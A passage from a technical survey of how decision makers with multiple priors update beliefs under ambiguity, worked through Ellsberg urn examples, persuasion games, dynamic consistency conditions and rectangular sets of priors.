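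In the main urn, both rules remove urns from the same end of the set. The lowest probability of "not yellow" is 7/12, which is 7/9 of the highest, so the decision maker discards nothing at thresholds up to 7/9. Above 7/9, the decision maker discards urns with few red balls, and red overtakes black at r = 4/5.

The rules come apart in Kovach's urn of red, blue and yellow balls, where three priors gave "not yellow" probabilities of 9/10, 8/10 and 4/10. Both extreme rules make the person indifferent between red and blue after the news, but the rules in between need not agree with them:

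| Rule | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Partial Bayesian, r = 13/18 | 11/26 | 1/4 |
| Relative maximum likelihood, w = 1/2 | 11/26 | 13/34 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two middle rows differ on blue because of the prior that gave the news a probability of 8/10, under which blue has an updated chance of only 1/4. The partial Bayesian updater keeps this prior. Cheng's rule drops it but keeps an even average of the other two, and that average gave the news a probability of only 13/20. Kovach thinks that anyone who still trusts a prior should also trust any prior that gave the news a higher probability.

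Kovach's axiom *monotone reduction consistency* expresses this in terms of choices. A prior p turns an act into a lottery that pays each of the act's outcomes with the probability p gives it. An MEU decision maker finds this lottery at least as good as the act, for every act, exactly when p is in their set of priors. An observer can therefore find out which priors the person still uses by offering such lotteries after the news. The axiom requires that if the person still uses the update of one prior, they also use the update of any other prior in C that gave E at least as high a probability.

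The other axiom, *weak planning consistency*, is the part of Pires's condition that Kovach keeps: if f_E x ≿ x, then f ≿_E x. For MEU preferences, this axiom amounts to the undershooting half of CR-UO. Under the usual MEU conditions and consequentialism, the two axioms hold exactly when the person uses partial Bayesian updating, with a threshold that may vary between events.

In response to this kind of rule, Cheng argues that likelihood is not the only thing that matters. Someone who takes their initial set seriously may want to preserve its shape, and rules based on a likelihood threshold violate DC-CS. The partial Bayesian updater in the table is an example. Its undershoot and overshoot on red are equal, which gives w = 1/2, but its undershoot on blue is zero, which gives w = 0, so no single weight fits both bets. DC-CS is about consistency between acts, unlike monotone reduction consistency,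 which is about consistency between priors.

Hill's own rule generalises the threshold. The decision maker has several nested sets of priors, with larger sets for beliefs held more confidently, and applies a lower threshold to the larger sets. If the news rules out every prior in the smallest set, they use a larger one. The drug investor can then become gradually more confident as results come in.

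Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, suggests that the original complaint about full Bayesian updating may be due to MEU itself. Suppose the decision maker gives each prior a cost c(p), which is higher for less plausible priors, and values an act at the minimum over p of its expected utility plus c(p). MEU is the case in which the cost is zero for priors in C and infinite for all others. Now define the conditional value of f as the x for which f_E x ∼ x, as before. With m(p) again the expected utility of f after updating p, the solution is

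x = the minimum, over all p with p(E) above zero, of m(p) + c(p)/p(E).

Dividing by p(E) raises the cost of a prior more if it gave E a lower probability. A prior with a cost of 0.01 ends up with a cost of about 0.011 if it gave E a probability of 9/10, and 0.1 if it gave E a probability of 1/10. Under MEU the division has no effect, because zero divided by p(E) is still zero. The same axiom that forces an MEU decision maker to treat all priors alike therefore lets someone with more finely graded attitudes discount priors that gave E a low probability.

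### Persuasion with ambiguous messages

Whether a result in economic theory holds can depend on the updating rule. In a *persuasion game*, a sender chooses how messages depend on the state of the world, and a receiver sees a message and acts. Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li showed that the sender can gain by making the messages ambiguous if the receiver is an MEU decision maker who uses full Bayesian updating. Cheng tests this on their example.

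The state is low or high with equal probability, and the receiver can take a low, middle or high action. The low action pays the receiver 3 in the low state and −1 in the high state, and the high action does the reverse. The middle action always pays 2. The sender gets −1, 0 or 1 from the low, middle and high actions, whatever the state. If the chance of the high state is q, the low action is worth 3 − 4q to the receiver, so they prefer the middle action once q reaches 1/4 and the high action once it reaches 3/4. With messages of known probabilities, the sender's best scheme makes q equal to 1/4 half the time and 3/4 half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2. (When the receiver is indifferent, they do what the sender prefers.)

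The ambiguous scheme uses three messages and two devices, and neither player knows which device is in use. For a number s between 0 and 1, one device works like this:

| Message | Chance in the low state | Chance in the high state | Overall chance | Chance of the high state after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2s/3 | 0 | s/3 | 0 |
| B | 3(1 − s)/4 | (1 − s)/4 | (1 − s)/2 | 1/4 |
| "High" | 1/4 + s/12 | 3/4 + s/4 | 1/2 + s/6 | 3/4 |

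The other device swaps A and B. A full Bayesian updater who receives A thinks the chance of the high state could be anything from 0 to 1/4. At 1/4, the low action is worth only 2, so they take the middle action, and they do the same after B. After "high", they take the high action. The sender's average payoff is 1/2 + s/6, which approaches 2/3 as s approaches 1.

But when s is close to 1, message A almost certainly came from the device in the table, because that device sends it about a third of the time and the other hardly ever does. A relative maximum likelihood updater with any w above 0 therefore no longer considers a chance as high as 1/4. The low action is now worth more than 2, so they take it after both A and B. The sender's payoff falls to s/3, less than the 1/2 available without ambiguity.

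The sender can prevent this by setting s = 3/5. Both devices then send A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 1/5, so the receiver can't infer anything about the device from the message. Every weight w leads to the same choices, and the sender gets 3/5. The gain over 1/2 is smaller than the one Beauchêne and colleagues found, but it does not require the receiver to use full Bayesian updating.

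The collapse at any w above 0 is specific to Cheng's rule. A partial Bayesian updater with threshold r keeps the less likely device as long as it sends the message at least r times as often as the other device does, so the sender can raise s to 3/(3 + 2r). At r = 1/2, s can be 3/4, and the sender's payoff is 5/8. Under this rule, a small departure from full Bayesian updating lowers the sender's payoff only a little, provided the sender knows r and adjusts the scheme.

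All of these gains rely on a receiver who does not follow the plan they would have made in advance. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy, when the voter prefers the new policy without further information. The politician arranges for the voter to receive one message if the policy is good and another if it is bad, but does not specify which is which. After either message, a full Bayesian updater considers both the best and the worst case possible and chooses the status quo. Before the message, though, the voter prefers the plan "always choose the new policy" to "always choose the status quo", because neither plan depends on the message.

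Cheng proves that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both players are MEU decision makers and the receiver keeps to the plan that was best in advance. The receiver's best plan against a set of devices is also a best plan against one particular device in the set. The sender would do at least as well using that device alone, because they judge the ambiguous scheme by its worst case. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) likewise finds no gain when the sender is an MEU decision maker. However, a sender who is neutral towards ambiguity can gain from using it with an MEU receiver, and can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff that leaves the receiver no worse off than with no information.

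## Fixing the act at the plan already chosen

Cheng's persuasion result assumes that the receiver does after the message what they planned before it. The urn example showed that neither full Bayesian nor maximum likelihood updating guarantees this. Both rules take their common act from an axiom, but the person made the plan with the actual payoff on yellow in mind. The remaining option is to use the plan itself as the common act.

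Making updated preferences depend on the plan already chosen means giving up one of the two parts into which Cheng divides consequentialism. The other part still holds, so once the person knows that E has occurred, changing an act's outcomes outside E does not change its rank. But the same ex ante preference and event can lead to different conditional rankings, depending on what the person chose earlier and what else they could have chosen. Critics object that this resembles honouring sunk costs.

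### Risk that the person has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended this dependence on the past. He defined people as inconsistent if, on reaching a decision, they choose differently from how they had planned. When someone's preferences are not separable across events, how they value an outcome depends partly on what could have happened instead. Machina argued that if such a person has run a risk that did not materialise, the risk is gone because they have already borne it, but it is still relevant.

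He proposed a rule for gambles with known odds, and Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, used its counterpart for acts, which is also the rule in Epstein and Le Breton's theorem. Let g be the act that the person chose before the news. For any acts f and k,

f is at least as good as k given E and g if and only if f_E g ≿ k_E g.

After hearing "not yellow", the urn decision maker therefore still counts what yellow would have paid, and both of Ellsberg's usual choices survive.

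Machina and Schmeidler were interested in probabilistically sophisticated people, and the rule suits such people well. It suits an MEU decision maker less well, because it reversed the ranking of black and red when the prize rose from 1 to 3, which no MEU ranking allows. Hanany and Klibanoff see little reason why someone with MEU preferences should switch to another kind when news arrives, so they look for a weaker link between the rankings before and after the news.

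### Protecting only the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff describe a choice problem by three things: the event E, the feasible set B, and the act g that the person chose from B. The feasible set contains every available act and every random choice among them. The conditional preference may depend on all three, but it must satisfy one condition:

if f is in B and f pays the same as g outside E, then g is at least as good as f given E, g and B.

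They call this dynamic consistency. To distinguish it from Cheng's DC, which covers all acts, call it DC-P, with P for plan.

DC-P does not apply to feasible acts that differ from g outside E, since the person would often prefer those with hindsight. Suppose someone spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events. On learning that E has occurred, they will wish they had spent the whole budget on E, but this does not mean they planned badly. DC-P also does not restrict how the person ranks two acts they turned down. People depart from a plan only by switching away from the act they chose, so a change in how they rank the others does not affect what they do.

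Without DC-P, a person may prefer to remain ignorant. Suppose yellow pays 1. A full Bayesian updater who will be told whether the ball is yellow knows they will switch from red to black, which lowers the value of their position from 2/3 to 7/12. Before the draw, they would give up as much as 1/12 to avoid the news.

### Building the updated set

Hanany and Klibanoff consider conditional preferences that follow MEU and use only Bayesian updates of priors in C. (They derive the second restriction from essentially the half of Pires's condition that Kovach keeps.) The rules in this class that satisfy DC-P are those that produce a set of updated priors as follows.

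1. Find the priors in C that support g. Under such a prior, g has at least as high an expected utility as any feasible act that agrees with it outside E. Because the acts agree there, only their payoffs on E matter, and applying Bayes' rule does not change the comparison.
2. Choose one supporting prior, r, and update it on E.
3. Add any other updated priors from C that value g at least as highly as the updated r does, keeping the set closed and convex.

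Step 3 makes r the worst prior for g, so the conditional value of g is its expected utility under the updated r. By step 1, no competing act has higher expected utility than g under the updated r. The conditional value of a competing act is a minimum over the updated priors, so it cannot exceed that act's expected utility under the updated r. Therefore g is still at least as good as every competing act.

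The procedure always has a starting point, because at least one of the priors that minimize g's expected utility before the news also supports g. The person can usually choose among several supporting priors. They get the largest set of updated priors compatible with DC-P by starting from the supporting prior that gives g the lowest expected utility after updating, then adding everything step 3 allows. Someone who thinks full Bayesian updating is right in principle can use this set to see how many priors they must drop to keep to their plans. If C is rectangular for E and its complement, they need not drop any.

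### What the urn decision maker keeps

When both bets pay 0 on yellow, the plan is to bet on black. Since there are 40 black balls, the priors that support this plan are those with at most 40 red balls. After updating, they give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7. When both bets pay 1 on yellow, the plan is to bet on red, which the priors with at least 40 red balls support. After updating, these give black a probability between 4/9 and 1/2. A full Bayesian updater would use the whole range from 4/9 to 4/7 in both problems.

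A set containing only an even chance of black and red would satisfy DC-P in both problems. To show that this is a coincidence, Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option, "Hedge", which pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. Adding Hedge does not change the best plan in either problem. When yellow pays 0, Hedge is worth 133/432, less than the 144/432 for black. When yellow pays 1, it is worth 93/144, less than the 96/144 for red. After the news, Hedge pays 19/36 for certain, which is slightly more than an even chance of winning 1 is worth. To stay with the plan, the decision maker must then value the planned colour at 19/36 or more.

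| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned bet | Black | Red |
| Largest range for the chance of black | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| Largest range when Hedge is available | 19/36 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

The two ranges in the last row do not overlap. With Hedge available, a decision maker who planned to bet on black keeps only urns with fewer than 36 red balls, and one who planned to bet on red keeps only urns with more than 44.

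The news is the same in both problems, so it cannot explain why the decision maker drops different urns. In the first problem, they drop the urns that made "not yellow" most likely, which are the ones a maximum likelihood updater would keep. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency, from a psychological point of view, as a form of rationalisation, in which the updated preferences support the earlier choice. Such updating is harder to accept for someone who thinks that updating should reflect only what the news reveals about the priors.

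The procedure also explains how a receiver could resist ambiguous messages. In Cheng's example of the politician and the voter, the voter plans to choose the new policy but does not know which message means that it is bad, and full Bayesian updating makes them abandon the plan. The voter prefers the new policy as long as the chance that it is bad is below 2/3, so the priors that support the plan put this chance at no more than 2/3. A voter who satisfies DC-P therefore considers at most the range from 0 to 2/3 after either message and has no reason to abandon the plan. This holds even though a message that makes a bad policy likely under one device makes it unlikely under the other.

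### Why the rest of the ranking cannot follow

DC-P protects only the chosen act. A natural strengthening, which Hanany and Klibanoff call DC1, requires that if f and k are feasible acts that agree with g outside E, and f ≿ k before the news, then f is at least as good as k afterwards. Machina and Schmeidler's rule satisfies DC1, but Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule can do so if conditional preferences must follow MEU. Their counterexample uses the urn.

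Let yellow pay 1, and let the feasible set consist of all acts (b, r, 1) with b, r ≥ 0 and 4b + 3r ≤ 29. If red pays at least as much as yellow, the worst prior is the one with 30 red balls, and the act is worth (4b + 3r + 5)/12. The act g = (5, 3, 1) is therefore worth 17/6, the most any feasible act is worth. Suppose the decision maker chooses g and then learns that the ball is not yellow.

1. Let β be the lowest chance of black in the updated set. The decision maker uses β to value every act that pays at least as much on black as on red, so g is now worth 3 + 2β.
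2. The feasible act (17/4, 4, 1) is now worth 4 + β/4, which is more than g if β is below 4/7.
3. The feasible act (23/4, 2, 1) is now worth 2 + 15β/4, which is more than g if β is above 4/7. To keep to the plan, the decision maker must therefore have β = 4/7.
4. Before the news, the feasible acts (4, 3, 1) and (27/4, 0, 1) were equally good, since both were worth 5/2. With β = 4/7, the first is worth 25/7 and the second 27/7. The tie has become a strict preference, which violates DC1.

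The payoff on yellow causes the problem. Before the news, the worst urn for an act depends on whether red pays more or less than yellow, so the decision maker evaluates (4, 3, 1) as if the urn held 30 red balls and (27/4, 0, 1) as if it held 50. After the news, yellow no longer matters, and the worst urn depends on whether red pays more or less than black. Red pays less than black in both acts, so the decision maker has to use the same odds for both, and no choice of updated priors can restore the old tie.

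Two other strengthenings also fail. DC2 would compare g with every act that agrees with it outside E, including infeasible ones. In the example above, (31/4, 0, 1) is as good as g before the news, but with β = 4/7 it is worth 31/7 afterwards, while g is worth only 29/7. DC3 would require any act that was strictly worse than g before the news to remain strictly worse. Let the feasible set contain (1, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1) and all mixtures of the two. The best plan is the even mixture, (2, 1, 1), which is worth 4/3 whatever the number of red balls. To keep to it after the news, the decision maker must have β = 1/2. But then (2, 1, 1) and the feasible act (3/2, 3/2, 1) are both worth 3/2, although the second was strictly worse before the news. So a person who satisfies DC-P may become indifferent between a plan they once strictly preferred and an alternative.

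Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto proposed a different kind of condition, which also conflicts with MEU. If cycling to work whatever the weather and walking to work whatever the weather are both optimal plans, then it must also be optimal to cycle if it is sunny and walk if it rains. Hanany and Klibanoff give an example with four states. States 1 and 3 each have probability p/2, states 2 and 4 each have probability (1 − p)/2, and p could be anything from 0 to 1. The act (1, 0, 0, 1) is worth 1/2, the same as a sure 1/2, because the probabilities of states 1 and 4 always sum to 1/2. But an act that follows the first plan in states 1 and 2 and the second in states 3 and 4 pays (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which is worth only 1/4 because it loses the payoff in state 4 that hedged the payoff in state 1.

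All of these impossibility results assume that the person follows MEU after the news. Without this assumption, the whole ranking can carry over, as it does in *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in research on AI alignment. adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) describes it as groundwork for a theory of learning when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Its updating rule uses both the event and the payoffs outside it. In the urn, let yellow pay t. After the news, the prior with chance a of red becomes a pair. One part is a set of weights, 1/3 on black and a on red, which need not add up to 1. The other is a constant, t(2/3 − a), which stands for the expected payoff on yellow and which an ordinary set of updated priors lacks. An act's value is its lowest weighted payoff plus constant over all the pairs, rescaled so that a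 sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. Black and red are worth 4/7 and 3/7 if t = 0, 1/2 each if t = 1/2, and 4/9 and 5/9 if t = 1. Since rescaling does not change the order, this is the same ranking as under Machina and Schmeidler's rule.

### The same plan from different options

A rule that depends on E and g but not on the rest of the feasible set would be simpler. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, under expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only such rule that satisfies DC-P. Under MEU, they prove that no such rule satisfies it (their Proposition 7).

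Their proof uses one plan, g = (2, 1, 1), and two feasible sets. The first contains (3/2, 3/2, 1), (3, 0, 1) and their mixtures, and the second contains (14/9, 14/9, 1), (22/9, 4/9, 1) and their mixtures. In both sets, g is the only optimal choice before the news. Let β again be the lowest chance of black after the news, so g is worth 1 + β.

- In the first set, (3, 0, 1) is worth 3β, so the decision maker abandons g if β is above 1/2.
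- In the second set, (14/9, 14/9, 1) is worth 14/9, so the decision maker abandons g if β is below 5/9.

No single β works for both sets. The decision maker must treat black and red as equally likely in the first problem and black as more likely in the second, although the ex ante preference, the event and the chosen act are the same in both.

The explanation again depends on red paying the same as yellow at (2, 1, 1). A small increase in the payoff on red makes the worst urn the one with 30 red balls, and a small decrease makes it the one with 50. Before the news, the decision maker would therefore turn down small trades between black and red at a range of exchange rates, including the rates in both feasible sets. One unit of red can be exchanged for one unit of black in the first set, but for only 4/5 of a unit in the second. After the news, black pays more than red near g, so the worst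 prior does not change and only one exchange rate leaves the decision maker content with g. That rate has to match the one the feasible set offered.

Of the feasible acts, only those that agree with g outside E and are not dominated on E by another such act need to affect the conditional ranking. The ranking also need not depend on which act the person picked when several were optimal, but removing that dependence can mean discarding priors that one of the choices would let the person keep. Suppose that yellow pays 0 and that the person can choose black, red, a payment of 4/7 on either colour, or any mixture of these. Before the news, the payment and the bet on black are tied for best, at 1/3 each. If the person chooses the payment, they may keep every prior in C, because no updated prior gives black a chance above 4/7 or red a chance above 5/9. They then value black at only 4/9. If they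 choose black, they can keep only the prior with 30 red balls.

Hanany and Klibanoff therefore consider another axiom, under which feasible acts that tie with g in advance, and agree with it outside E, must still tie after the news. In this example, the axiom leaves only the prior with 30 red balls, whichever act the person chose. It is compatible with DC-P, but they have no strong view on whether a person should satisfy it. Making the ranking fully independent of the chosen act can remove all ambiguity. In another of their examples, the person's probability for one state given E can range from 0.125 to 0.6 after one optimal choice and from 0.6 to 7/9 after another. A ranking that doesn't depend on which of the two they chose must use exactly 0.6.

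To predict a person's choice after the news, an observer therefore needs to know more than the person's priors and the event. Two people with the same priors who hear the same news may bet on different colours because one had turned down an option that the other never had.

### Least favourable priors

Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose a procedure before seeing the data. A *decision rule* assigns an action to every possible data set, and a *minimax* rule is one whose worst performance across all states of the world is as good as possible. Such a rule is a plan made before the data arrive. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask what beliefs would lead a statistician to follow the plan after seeing the data.

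Lim and Park treat the choice of a rule as a game against Nature, which picks a probability distribution over states to make the statistician do as badly as possible. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is a *least favourable prior*, and the minimax rule maximises expected utility under it. They prove that after any data this prior does not rule out, the action the rule prescribes is optimal under the updated prior. The prior depends on which rules are available and on whether the statistician measures performance by payoff or by regret.

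This closely resembles Hanany and Klibanoff's construction, in which the person also updates a prior that supports the plan. Lim and Park note that the two updates can differ, because a least favourable prior must solve the whole game, not just support the plan after one event. The earlier example with a payment of 4/7 on black or red shows the difference. If the person chose the payment, every prior in C supported it. But only the prior with 30 red balls is least favourable, because the best the person could achieve against a known prior is lowest there, at 1/3.

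Lim and Park use the updated prior to test whether a statistician would want to follow the rule that minimises the greatest regret. In their example, which comes from the economist Jörg Stoye, a coin toss assigns each patient to one of two treatments, and the rule selects the treatment with the larger excess of successes over failures. Suppose treatment 0 succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and treatment 1 for 99 of 100. The excesses are 100 and 98, so the rule selects treatment 0, even though treatment 1's success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

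Every least favourable prior in this problem puts probability one on success rates that differ by about 2.3 percentage points, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot change that, whatever the data. The statistician can therefore justify treatment 0 only with beliefs that the results make highly implausible. Fair coin flips would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, but the conflict does not depend on the uneven split. In Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, cases in which the rule selects treatment 0 but a standard one-sided test favours treatment 1 are common enough to matter, especially when both success rates are close to 0 or 1.

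Lim and Park conclude that in such cases the plan is at fault. In Hanany and Klibanoff's model, the decision maker is less exposed to this problem, because every belief they can hold after the news is an update of a prior they already took seriously. A statistician who follows a minimax rule does not restrict the priors in this way, since Nature may choose any distribution over the states.

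## Sets of priors for which the common act does not matter

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keep a person to their plan by letting options they have given up affect what they want later. A person whose set of priors has the right shape for the news they expect doesn't need these rules. They can update every prior, ignore payoffs that can no longer occur, and still never abandon a plan.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identified which sets have this shape. In their model, a person consumes something in each period and learns more about the state over time. The model fixes in advance what the person could learn and when. After each possible piece of news, the person ranks acts by MEU, ignoring states that the news has ruled out. Dynamic consistency here means that if two acts give the same consumption now, and one will be at least as good as the other whatever the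 person learns next, then it is at least as good now.

Ghirardato's axiom is nearly the same as Epstein and Schneider's, but he imposed it at every event and so arrived at expected utility. Epstein and Schneider impose theirs only at events in the fixed sequence. By Siniscalchi's equivalence, P2 then has to hold only for those events, so the set of priors can contain more than one.

### Rectangular sets

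Suppose the person will learn whether E or its complement D has occurred. Any prior then has three parts: the probability of E, the updated probabilities within E and the updated probabilities within D. A set of priors is *rectangular* for the partition {E, D} if one can take each part from a different prior in the set and the resulting combination,

p(E) × (a second prior updated on E) + (1 − p(E)) × (a third prior updated on D),

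is always in the set too. Every set contains the combinations whose parts come from a single prior. Rectangularity therefore requires a set to be large enough to contain the others.

With a rectangular set, the minimum splits into two steps. Let m be the expected utility of f on E under the second prior and n that of h on D under the third. The composite act f_E h is then worth p(E) × m + (1 − p(E)) × n under the combination. Since the three parts vary independently, the lowest total always uses the lowest m and the lowest n. Call these v(f) and w(h). Then

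V(f_E h) = the minimum, over every probability e that the set gives E, of e × v(f) + (1 − e) × w(h).

The person first finds the worst case within each event and then the worst probability for the event itself.

The common act h can still change which e is worst, but it cannot change the ranking of f_E h and g_E h. If v(f) is greater than v(g), then f_E h is worth more than g_E h at every positive e, so its minimum is higher too, whatever h is. P2 therefore holds for comparisons on E. A full Bayesian updater also assigns f the value v(f) after learning E. So for every h, the conditions f ∼_E x, v(f) = x and f_E h ∼ x_E h are equivalent. The equivalence of the first and last conditions is CR in one direction and DC in the other.

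Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse. Suppose a person follows MEU with the set C before the news and with the sets C_E and C_D after it, and satisfies CR for both events.

1. Take any act f, and let x and y be its conditional certainty equivalents given E and given D. Applying CR to E and then to D gives f ∼ x_E y.
2. The act x_E y has one payoff on E and one on D, so its value depends only on the probability of E. It is the minimum of e × x + (1 − e) × y over the probabilities that C gives E.
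3. Since x is the lowest expected utility of f over C_E, and y is the lowest over C_D, the value of f is its lowest expected utility over all combinations of an e from C, a member of C_E and a member of C_D.

These combinations form a closed and convex set, and only one such set can represent a given MEU ranking, so the set must be C. C is therefore rectangular, and updating all its priors on E gives C_E. Consistency thus determines both the shape of the set and the updating rule. Amarante and Siniscalchi (2019) later published a simple proof of the connection in *Recursive maxmin preferences and rectangular priors*.

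With more than two periods, the person repeats the two steps at each stage, working back from the end. Economists call this model *recursive multiple priors*.

### Enlarging the urn's set

The urn's set C is not rectangular with respect to learning whether the ball is yellow. With 30 red balls, "not yellow" has probability 7/12, and black has probability 4/7 given "not yellow". With 50 red balls, these probabilities are 3/4 and 4/9. A rectangular set containing both priors would also contain one that combines 7/12 with 4/9, which gives black probability 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27. C contains no such prior, because every prior in C gives black probability 1/3.

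The *rectangular hull* of a set of priors is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the hull of C, the probability e of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability b of black given "not yellow" ranges independently from 4/9 to 4/7. The priors in the hull are (eb, e(1 − b), 1 − e). The bet on black is worth the lowest value of eb when yellow pays 0, and 1 minus the highest value of e(1 − b) when yellow pays 1.

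| Bet | Worth under C | Worth under the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Black, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 7/27 |
| Red, yellow pays 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Black, yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Red, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 4/7 |

Betting on black is now better in both cases, by 1/108 and by 1/84. The hull has the same updated priors as C, so a full Bayesian updater still bets on black after learning "not yellow". Enlarging C to the hull changes only the plan. When yellow pays 1, someone who would have planned to bet on red under C and then switched to black now plans to bet on black from the start.

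So the decision maker no longer makes Ellsberg's usual choices. Epstein and Schneider get the same reversal in their own version of the urn and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. The probability of black, which was exactly 1/3, now ranges from 7/27 to 3/7, so the decision maker values the bet on black as if the urn held about 31 black balls, although they know it holds 40.

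The damage is worse when the original set is wider, as in the climate example of Bastianello and colleagues. In the matching set for the 120-ball urn, the number of red balls can be anything from 0 to 80. The hull then combines the prior with no yellow balls and the prior with no red ones into a prior under which black is certain. The bet on "red or yellow" is therefore worth 0 and the bet on black is worth 1/9, so the person prefers to bet on the 40 black balls rather than on the other 80.

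Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal because, they argue, news about yellow does not align with what the person knows and so adds ambiguity. They derive the hull by asking how a panel of experts should grow. The new panel must agree with the old one about bets on which event will occur, and about everything once the event is known, and every existing expert must keep their veto. The hull is the largest panel that meets these conditions.

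They also quote the opposite view of Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. The bet on black supports this view. Someone who holds the bet before the draw has no further decision to make, so an announcement about yellow cannot change what they win. It is hard to see why expecting the announcement should lower the bet's value from 1/3 to 7/27.

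A set that is rectangular for one kind of news may not be rectangular for another. C is already rectangular for learning whether the ball is *black*, since all its priors agree on the chance of that, but the hull is not. Given "not black", a full Bayesian updater with either set values the bet on red at 3/8. Under C, (t, 1, 0) is as good as (t, 3/8, 3/8) whatever black pays. Under the hull, the common act matters again, since (0, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 7/16, 7/16), while (3/8, 1, 0) is as good as (3/8, 3/8, 3/8).

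### What the larger set represents

Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws a person considers possible from the set of priors that represents their preferences. The second set also reflects how the person reasons, including how they work back from later choices. A person who chooses as if black had probability 7/27 can therefore still know that there are 40 black balls. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* builds an axiomatic model on this distinction. The person starts from objective information about probabilities and takes its rectangular hull as their subjective set. In the most specific model of Gajdos and colleagues, the person instead shrinks the information set.

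In many applications, no enlargement is necessary. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is an *ambiguous random walk*, a quantity that rises or falls by 1 in each period. Suppose the chance of a rise is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4 in every period, and past moves do not narrow the range. Specifying beliefs one step ahead in this way always produces a rectangular set. A bet that pays 1 if the first two moves match is worth 1/4, because whichever way the first move goes, the chance that the second matches it could be as low as 1/4.

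The same range can also describe the belief that one fixed chance q, known only to be between 1/4 and 3/4, governs every move. The moves then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 1/2, so the bet is worth 1/2. After the first move, a full Bayesian updater values it at 1/4 whichever way the move went. Under the hull, the bet is worth 1/4 from the start, which removes the inconsistency. But the hull includes laws under which the chance of a rise depends on the previous move, and the person had ruled those laws out.

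Epstein and Schneider discuss sets that need enlarging, such as the set of all laws within some distance of a reference law. They know of no intuitive choice that enlarging these sets would reverse, in the way that enlargement reverses Ellsberg's, though they admit they cannot rule one out. Such a choice is easy to find when the chance is fixed but unknown. Someone who thinks the bet on matching moves has at least an even chance of winning can reasonably prefer it to a sure 2/5, but enlarging the set to its hull reverses that preference.

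### Planning only for the news one expects

Hill defends rectangular sets differently. His version of dynamic consistency considers only the messages a person expects. If f is at least as good as g after every such message, f must be at least as good as g now, and strictly better now if it is strictly better after at least one of them.

The urn shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the decision maker thinks that with probability q they will hear nothing, and that otherwise they will hear whether the ball is yellow. If they hear nothing, they keep C. If they hear "not yellow", they update every prior in it. One set of priors that makes them consistent values each act at

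q × (its value under C) + (1 − q) × (its value under the hull).

When yellow pays 0, black is worth more than red under both C and the hull. When yellow pays 1, red is worth 1/12 more than black under C and 1/84 less under the hull, so the decision maker prefers red if q, the probability of hearing nothing, is above 1/8. Ellsberg's choices are then compatible with consistency.

If a person is sure to learn exactly which event in a partition has occurred, Hill's consistency allows the sets that are rectangular for that partition and no others. The urn's C would suit someone who expects to learn whether the ball is black, or its exact colour, or nothing. For Hill, rectangularity thus follows from assuming that the person and the economist have the same decision tree in mind, so an economist who finds that a person's priors are not rectangular should recheck the tree.

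This makes the case for rectangular sets less arbitrary, but the sets can still include other values for a known probability. With q = 2/3, the figure in Hill's example, the chance of black runs from 25/81 to 23/63. In that example, an investor has solid evidence that one outcome has probability 1/3, yet her set allows anything from 5/18 to 17/36. The argument also depends on expectations an observer cannot see directly. Hill proposes inferring them from the options a person wants to keep open for a later choice, since they will give up only options that would be best after none of the messages they expect.

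He applies the same idea to people who prefer not to be informed, such as the full Bayesian updater who would give up as much as 1/12 to avoid the news about yellow. He objects that such calculations use the same set of priors for both options, although agreeing to hear the news changes what the person expects to learn and so may change their priors. He proves that free information is never unwelcome, in any choice problem, if and only if the set of priors after accepting it lies inside the set after declining it.

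Suppose the decision maker already expected to hear whether the ball is black. If they will also hear whether it is yellow, they will learn the exact colour and can keep C. If they will hear only whether it is yellow, their new set must be rectangular for that report, and the only such sets inside C are single priors. Every prior in C gives black 1/3, so two different priors in C have different probabilities for "not yellow" and different updates on it. Combining one prior's probability for "not yellow" with the other's update gives black a probability other than 1/3. To be sure of welcoming the report, the decision maker would therefore have to settle on one composition of the urn when they agreed to hear it.

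Hill's explanation for someone who keeps a larger set is that they believe the offered news would deprive them of other news they had expected. This does not fit a person who had expected no news. By adopting the hull, that person would instead lose their knowledge of the number of black balls.

### When enlarging the set leaves preferences alone

Statisticians who use a set of priors can choose a whole decision rule before seeing the data, or wait and choose the action with the best worst case over the updated priors. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that waiting is equivalent to choosing in advance with the hull, and asks whether the hull preserves the original ranking of actions that do not depend on the data. The bet on black is such an action, and the hull changed its value.

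In Lim's main example, an official must approve or reject a policy. The policy's effect in a studied population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. A study shows the correct sign of the effect in the studied population with probability p ≥ 1/2. The official's set contains every prior that fits these facts and makes the average effect in the target population zero. If the payoff is the effect in the target population for approval and 0 for rejection, both are worth 0 before the study.

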